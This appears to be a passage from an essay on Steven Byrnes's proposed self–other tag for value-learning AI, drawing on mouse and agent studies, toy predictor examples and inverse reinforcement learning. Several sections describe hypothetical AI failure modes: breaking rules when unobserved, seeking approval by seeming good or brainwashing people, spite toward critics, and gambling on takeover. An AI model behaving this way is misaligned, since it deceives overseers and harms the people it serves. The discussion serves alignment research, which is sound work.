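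Here "self" means that the red agent is out of the blue agent's range, and "other" means that it is close. Luring works only when someone is following, so a blue agent that reacts less to the red agent's presence will be worse at luring it. The blue agent could therefore have become less deceptive by taking less notice of the red agent, which is close to the opposite of empathy.

Even if the training increases something like empathy, this may not be enough to make a system kind. In Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit, compassion for a friend and spite toward a rival both depend on representing the other person's feelings.

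### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, used "shared" in another sense, to mean activity that rose and fell together in two animals as they interacted. This doesn't require any neuron to respond to both self and other. If one mouse has neurons that track its own movements and its partner has neurons that track the first mouse's movements, activity in the two sets will rise and fall together.

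The researchers recorded from the upper medial prefrontal cortex of 27 pairs of mice. For each pair of mice, they looked for a weighted sum of one mouse's neural activity and a weighted sum of the other's that varied together as much as possible, then for a second such set of sums, and so on. They called the activity in these sums shared and the rest unique. About 30% of the variation was shared in inhibitory neurons, compared with about 5% in excitatory neurons. When a divider separated the mice, the researchers found no significant shared activity.

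The unique activity mostly reflected the mouse's own behaviour and contained almost no information about its partner. The shared activity reflected both animals, including behaviour by the partner that wasn't coordinated with the mouse's own. The two came largely from different neurons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this separation could help the cortex send different information to different areas. An area that received only the unique activity could treat it as information about the animal itself, while one that received the shared activity would still have to distinguish between the two animals.

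The team then trained pairs of artificial agents to play a simple game. An explorer earned points for visiting new tiles, and a chaser earned points for colliding with the explorer. Each had its own network of 256 units. As the agents learned, their networks developed shared activity like that of the mice. Agents that were not rewarded for interacting developed almost none, even when they could see each other, so seeing the same things was not enough to produce it. The chaser represented its partner's behaviour more strongly than the explorer did, as did the more aggressive mouse in a pair.

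In the agents, the researchers could test what the shared activity did by removing it from the chaser just before the network chose a move. To remove one direction u, which has a length of 1, from the activity a, they would calculate:

remaining activity = a − (a · u)u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4). After the researchers removed the ten strongest shared directions in this way, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, stayed farther from it and kept it in view for less time. Removing a similar amount of other activity, chosen at random, did not significantly reduce collisions.

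The chaser evidently needed this activity to chase, but the activity contained information about where the explorer was going, and any chaser would do worse without that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that it matters whether the two networks' activity rises and falls together. A better comparison would remove the same amount of information about the explorer from the chaser's unique activity, if that activity contained enough.

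The group has since studied cooperation in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Weizhe Hong, the senior author of both studies, said in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that mice and agents again developed similar strategies and neural representations. These similarities may reflect the tasks more than anything specific to brains, because any system that earns rewards by responding to a partner has to represent what the partner does.

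### A readable difference is not a gate

None of these systems has the problem that Byrnes's flag is meant to solve. In his account, the hypothalamus is innate and must react to what a learning part of the brain represents. A language model has no such innate part. The same training adjusts all its layers, so later layers can learn to use whatever direction earlier layers use to represent the other party's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that language models have no evolved circuitry for emotion and learned their emotion concepts from text. Their results suggest that learning can separate two people's emotions without innate detectors, but they don't show how a circuit that doesn't learn could use that separation.

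The overlap experiments avoid the problem in another way. Carauleanu and colleagues labeled which prompts were about the model and which were about Bob, and the training relied on those labels. Nobody labels a child's thoughts like this, so in Byrnes's account the flag has to do it. The chaser does have a built-in reward, but it earns that reward by colliding with the explorer. The reward doesn't depend directly on how well the explorer is doing, so there is no signal of another's state for a gate to admit or block.

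A gate would have to make a system respond differently to an emotion depending on whose it is. The blackmail experiment shows that represented emotions can affect a model's choices, but the vectors it used came from stories and resemble those for the current speaker. A closer test would strengthen either the current speaker's anger vector or the other party's while the model writes a reply. If the model attacked the user in the first case and tried to calm them in the second, the distinction between self and other would be controlling its reaction. Even then, the model might only be reproducing what it has read about how people respond to anger in others.

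## Using a self–other tag in a value-learning system

A value-learning system is an artificial agent that learns its goals or a model of what people want. Its designers might want it to care about people in the way Byrnes thinks people care about each other. The agent would have a predictor that has learned what is good or bad for the agent itself, and it would also run this predictor on its model of whoever it is thinking about. The designers would have to decide how to tag the runs that are about someone else, and what the tag should change.

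### Why shared representation does not produce lasting concern

Perhaps the agent needs no self–other tag, because representing its own feelings and another person's in similar ways would be enough to make it kind. *Against empathy-by-default* quotes Beren Millidge, who argued in 2023 that empathy arises from this similarity. A brain can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it has to estimate rewards from the situations it has been in. If it represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" by similar patterns, its estimate for one should affect its estimate for the other, even if its innate rewards are entirely selfish.

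Byrnes replies that a learner soon tells similar situations apart. A child who loves tofu may feel positive about feta on first seeing it, but after one bite judges feta on its own merits. "I'm eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are just as easy to tell apart, because the child gets fed only in the first case. The two thoughts still overlap somewhat, but Byrnes argues that the overlap is too small to keep the child caring about what Ahmed eats.

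A small example, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how learning removes the concern. A predictor estimates how bad an event is for the agent from two features, each of which is 1 or 0:

predicted harm = w₁ × (harm occurs) + w₂ × (it happens to someone else)

Harm to the agent has the features (1, 0) and a target of 1. Harm to another has the features (1, 1) and a target of 0, because the agent itself feels nothing. After each event, the predictor adjusts its weights:

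change in weight = learning rate × (target − prediction) × feature

If the predictor learns only from harm to the agent, the second feature is always 0, so w₂ never changes. If w₂ started at 0, the predictor ends up responding as strongly to another's harm as to the agent's. If it also learns from harm to another, only the weights 1 and −1 fit both kinds of event, so training removes the response to another's harm. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first event in which another is harmed lowers that response from 1 to 0.8. After ten events of each kind in alternation, it is about 0.23.

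| What the predictor learns from | w₁ | w₂ | Response to own harm | Response to another's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the agent only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm to the agent and to others | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, when harm to others costs the agent 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |

The last row represents an objection from a reader of Byrnes's post. Among very social animals, other individuals' well-being often predicts one's own, so an animal might learn to care about others without any special circuit. Byrnes answered that people drop habits when their situation changes. As a child he learned not to drive, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. The response of 0.3 in the example lasts only as long as other people's misfortunes make the agent worse off, so it may disappear if the agent becomes powerful enough not to need anyone.

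The example is much simpler than a real network, which has thousands of features, no single one of which means "someone else". In a real network, the two kinds of harm would overlap only partly, so the response to another's harm would start below 1. The second weight also might not start at 0. If it started at −0.4, the response would be 0.6, and nothing would ever correct it. An agent's concern for others would then depend partly on how its designers happened to initialise it. The example also assumes that something has already sorted the agent's own harms from other people's, which is the tag's job.

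### What the mark should change

As in Byrnes's account of the brain, the tag has to stop the predictor from learning when the query is about someone else. It also has to send the predictor's output for those queries somewhere different. In the first row of the table, the predictor outputs 1 whoever suffers the harm, so an agent that received only this number would react to a stranger's broken arm as it would to its own.

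The detector that supplies the mark must also be protected from learning the wrong thing. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes thinks the brain does this by keeping the detector running when nobody is there but letting it learn only while a person is physically present. If it also learned from thoughts of absent friends, it would gradually stop counting those friends as people, because no faces or voices follow those thoughts.

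Byrnes illustrates the benefit by imagining that an all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of peaceful aliens whom no human will ever meet. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is itself unpleasant. He contrasts this with an AI whose reward depends only on its outward behaviour. If that AI gains by breaking a rule unobserved, its training rewards the breach, and it learns to do it again.

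Pausing the learning creates other difficulties. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains that an agent whose motives fit its reward function too closely will exploit any mistake in it. Pausing helps with that, but the agent's desires then depend on what it happened to learn beforehand. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution.

### How a tag could fail

An agent without a working tag would treat other people's distress as its own. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says that people who take on someone's distress may help, but may also shut the sufferer out. He adds in the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025) that the worse the feeling is, the more tempting it is to shut them out. Someone may pick up one piece of litter in a park but walk away from a dumpster's worth. A robot might also protect the wrong body, pulling back its own gripper when a person's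 hand gets too close to a stove. Designers could test for this by putting a person in danger while the agent is safe, and letting the agent either help or leave. If it leaves, they could weaken the distress signal and route it away from the agent's self-protective reactions, so that helping is the easier way to end the signal.

The tag could also work while the reaction to it has the wrong sign. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) points out how much depends on one small piece of code. A program such as AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing them, becomes very good at losing if its designers reward losses instead of wins. An agent with Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit would find its critics' misery rewarding if it classed them as enemies. Testers could check for this by obstructing and insulting the agent, then giving it easy opportunities to help or harm them while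 nobody seems to be monitoring it.

The obvious remedy is to stop the friend-or-enemy value from falling below zero, so that the agent can be indifferent to someone but never spiteful. People's feelings don't always match the sign of this value. A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that one can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier and still oppose him. But removing spite from the reward function might not remove it from behaviour. In Byrnes's example, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, so Carol can please Doris by getting angry at Ella for being dishonest. An agent that wanted Doris's approval could likewise learn to punish Ella without any built-in pleasure in her suffering.

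Crude detectors are easy to fool. Newly hatched geese will follow a boot if they see one instead of their mother at the right age. *Social drives 1* counts people's concern for teddy bears as the same kind of mistake, along with Blake Lemoine's attempt to help the chatbot LaMDA. An agent could likewise spend resources on dolls instead of on people who need them. Byrnes also worries that an AI trained among other AIs could develop compassion for them but not for humans.

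Testers should therefore show the agent dolls, cartoons, synthetic voices and chatbots, as well as people whom a face or voice detector might miss, such as someone wearing a mask or speaking through a device. Byrnes would build the detectors with ordinary machine learning and tune them only to people, relying on people's wish to treat animals well to benefit animals. Text is harder because a chatbot that learned from human writing gives a detector few clues, and the agent may need other evidence that a person is typing. Designers must also decide when the detector should stop learning. In Byrnes's sketch of the geese, learning stops permanently a few hours after it starts, so a gosling that has chosen a boot can't correct the mistake. A detector that keeps learning can correct such a mistake, but it can also drift.

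An agent may also learn to escape sympathy by not seeing people as people, as Byrnes thinks humans sometimes do. *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* (Fiske, 2009) describes categorising someone as human, with a mind, as the first step towards empathy, so an agent that avoided this step would avoid the empathy that follows. To use invented numbers, if the agent loses 5 points while it attends to a suffering person, 2 by helping and none by looking away, it scores highest by looking away.

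One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* considered whether a learner would unlearn the concepts that make it feel concern, and concluded that those concepts are usually too useful for other things to lose. This seems right, but an agent can keep a concept and still avoid applying it. To detect this, designers could record how strongly the detector responds to the same people when they are happy and when they are in pain. If the response to pain falls during training while the response to happiness stays the same, the agent is learning to avoid applying the concept to people in pain.

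Byrnes asks why people ever attend to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds their attention, that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, and that they have separate drives such as love and an interest in other people. He proposes making it somewhat rewarding for an AI to pay attention to people. Designers could also run the detector directly on the camera's images, so that the agent can't affect it by choosing what to think about, although the agent could still point the camera elsewhere.

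Even a perfect tag helps little if the agent's own states don't correspond to human ones. A robot that can replace a broken gripper in a minute has learned that such damage hardly matters, and would underestimate how bad a broken hand is for a person. Byrnes describes a milder version of this mistake in people, who sometimes put others in situations that they would enjoy themselves but the others don't. Designers could compare the agent's predictions with what people report feeling, especially about things the agent has never experienced, such as hunger or grief.

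In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers three ways to give an AI usable concepts of human feelings. It could have human-like emotions itself and learn to recognise them. It could form the concepts by learning to predict what people do in a large amount of video, and programmers could then find and label them inside the network. Or programmers could write the concepts by hand, which he suspects is incoherent, because most of what matters about an emotion is how it relates to everything else. He leans towards the second option. That would solve the robot's problem with broken hands, but the agent's concern would no longer come from a predictor that learned from the agent's own experience. The self–other tag would also be less necessary, because the label would already identify the feeling as a person's.

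### Which human reactions to copy

Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, the two rewards that concern enemies. He also says people probably don't want teenage angst, bloodlust or status-seeking in an AI. Reciprocal anger belongs on the same list, since an agent that met a user's anger with its own could turn a complaint into a quarrel. The agent would still have to recognise that Zoe is angry, and whether she is angry at it, because it may have made a mistake that she wants it to fix. The tag would then pass the information that she is angry to whatever plans the agent's next action, without making the agent angry.

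Leaving anger out makes a sympathetic agent easier to manipulate. *Social drives 1* notes that if you care about someone's feelings, they can manipulate you with the feelings they display. Anger gives people some protection against this because it makes them risky to exploit. An agent with sympathy but no anger would need another defence, such as a limit on what it will give up for someone who seems upset.

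Byrnes would keep the two rewards that concern friends, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He considers Sympathy Reward dangerous on its own, because a powerful agent that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently. He argues that people have a weak version of this motive, which gives them some reason to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Approval Reward usually stops them, because they take pride in respecting other people's wishes.

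For Approval Reward, the tag must show not only whose feeling it is but also that the feeling is about the agent. People get this information almost effortlessly from eye contact. An AI could acquire sympathy by watching videos, but nobody in a video is thinking about the AI, so it would have to learn about approval by talking with real people. Byrnes points out that parents can't choose whose approval matters to their teenagers, but programmers could make that choice for an AI by using a video classifier.

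The danger is that the agent would learn only to seem good. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying works in practice as a penalty for getting caught lying. An agent that cared only about people's approval could get more of it by brainwashing them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he weighs whether human decency depends on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more capable agent would not face. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying someone if he is sure he is right. He takes this to mean that he mainly cares about being honest, and concludes that pride in one's honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, though not automatically. His evidence is his own introspection, and he has never held that kind of power.

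Byrnes would therefore prefer the agent's honesty to develop from something it likes for its own sake. Someone who loves wine may come to admire other enthusiasts and then take pride in being a connoisseur. He thinks an agent that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things might similarly come to take pride in telling people the truth. He is unsure of the mechanism and admits the idea may appeal to him because it describes his own temperament.

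The two rewards would also have to be in balance. Byrnes reasons that extremely strong sympathy would override every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so there should be a range in between where sympathy influences behavior without dominating it. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. It also doesn't follow that any setting within the range is safe.

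### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a different approach to learning what people value. The designer gives a program a record of someone's choices, and the program works out which reward function would make those choices sensible:

P(reward function | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward function) × P(reward function)

In an assistance game, the machine's goal is the reward function it infers. The person and the machine are both scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn about it from the person's behavior.

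In both cases the designer specifies whose preferences the machine infers. The machine doesn't have to run its own anger circuits to understand Zoe, because her anger is evidence about what she wants. Its concern for her also has no reason to fade. The target for harm to another person was 0 in the two-feature example, but in an assistance game with Zoe it is her loss from the harm, because she and the machine share the same score.

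A tag can still help the machine keep track of who did what. For example, suppose a user and an autopilot steer a wheelchair together. At one junction, the user turns left five times and right once, while the autopilot turns right four times. The program finds that the user goes left 83% of the time if it counts only her turns, but 50% if it counts all ten. The more the autopilot turns right, the more she will seem to want to go right. A program can easily avoid this error by checking a log of its own commands. The problem is harder when one network has learned to represent both parties' actions and nobody has labelled which is which.

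Byrnes makes a related complaint in the comments on *Reward Function Design*. He writes that mathematical proposals for what an AI should want usually gloss over how to find the parts of a learned model that correspond to a human or to a human's desires. An assistance game contains a symbol for the person, but once the machine learns its own concepts, something has to connect that symbol to its concept of Zoe. The conspecific flag is meant to solve this problem in the brain.

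A tag can show that a choice was Zoe's, but the system must still infer whether she made it by mistake and how much her wishes should count against her landlord's. The tag also doesn't help when the designer has written down the wrong goal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes a method for that case, in which the system treats the written reward function as evidence about the one the designer had in mind, so that it can judge when to trust the written one.

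The two approaches can work together. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes put his work in the same field as inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, along with ideas such as rewarding curiosity. Feelings could be most useful as evidence when there are few choices to observe. For example, a baby does little that would reveal a reward function, but people can tell when it is unhappy.

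### Doubts about brain-like designs

Byrnes's proposals are for a machine that nobody has built. He assumes that researchers will find out how the cortex produces intelligence and use that knowledge to build an agent that learns mainly from rewards. He says that aligning such an agent would be different from, and much harder than, aligning today's language models. He accepts that *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is moot if his assumptions are wrong. One of his readers thinks the question matters for language models too, because their developers also train them with rewards.

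Other readers questioned the comparison with the brain. Byrnes contrasts a person, who can learn to drive with little instruction, with self-driving cars, which have taken many experts and billions of dollars to develop. Two readers replied that the person benefits from evolution, years of everyday experience, and roads that engineers spent a century redesigning for human drivers. On this view, the contrast is weak evidence about reward functions. Another reader asked why anyone believes the brain has a reward function, and Byrnes acknowledged that neuroscientists disagree, partly over how broadly to define reinforcement learning.

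Copying sympathy may also be the wrong aim. In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy is a poor guide to doing good, although he favours compassion and kindness. Byrnes accepts part of this criticism. Sympathy for one person can lead someone to harm another person, or to comfort a friend in a way that leaves the friend worse off later.

One reader of *Reward Function Design* would avoid human-like motives altogether and make the AI averse to risk, whatever it values. The proposal uses a standard formula from economics:

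utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the resources the AI gets and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. If α is 1, a guaranteed payment of 1 is worth 0.63, while a 50% chance of 1,000 is worth only 0.5. Such an AI would rather accept a modest wage than gamble on taking over the world, and its designers wouldn't need to know whose feelings it was representing. This works only if the AI believes that people will pay it and a takeover remains risky. Training must also make the AI averse to risk, and Byrnes points out in the same discussion that an agent's motives may not match its reward function.

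Byrnes does not claim to have a solution. In the comments on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he says he wasn't suggesting that an AI with Approval Reward is definitely a great plan. He also admits that his scheme would seem crazy and convoluted to someone who knew about algorithms but had never met a human. Human social instincts normally develop in a human body, among people of roughly equal power, and an AI would have neither. Designers would have to set the strength of each drive by trial and error, which Byrnes calls "terrifyingly hard" because the real world will always differ from the test. Above all, they can't safely give an agent overwhelming power to find out whether it still cares about people.
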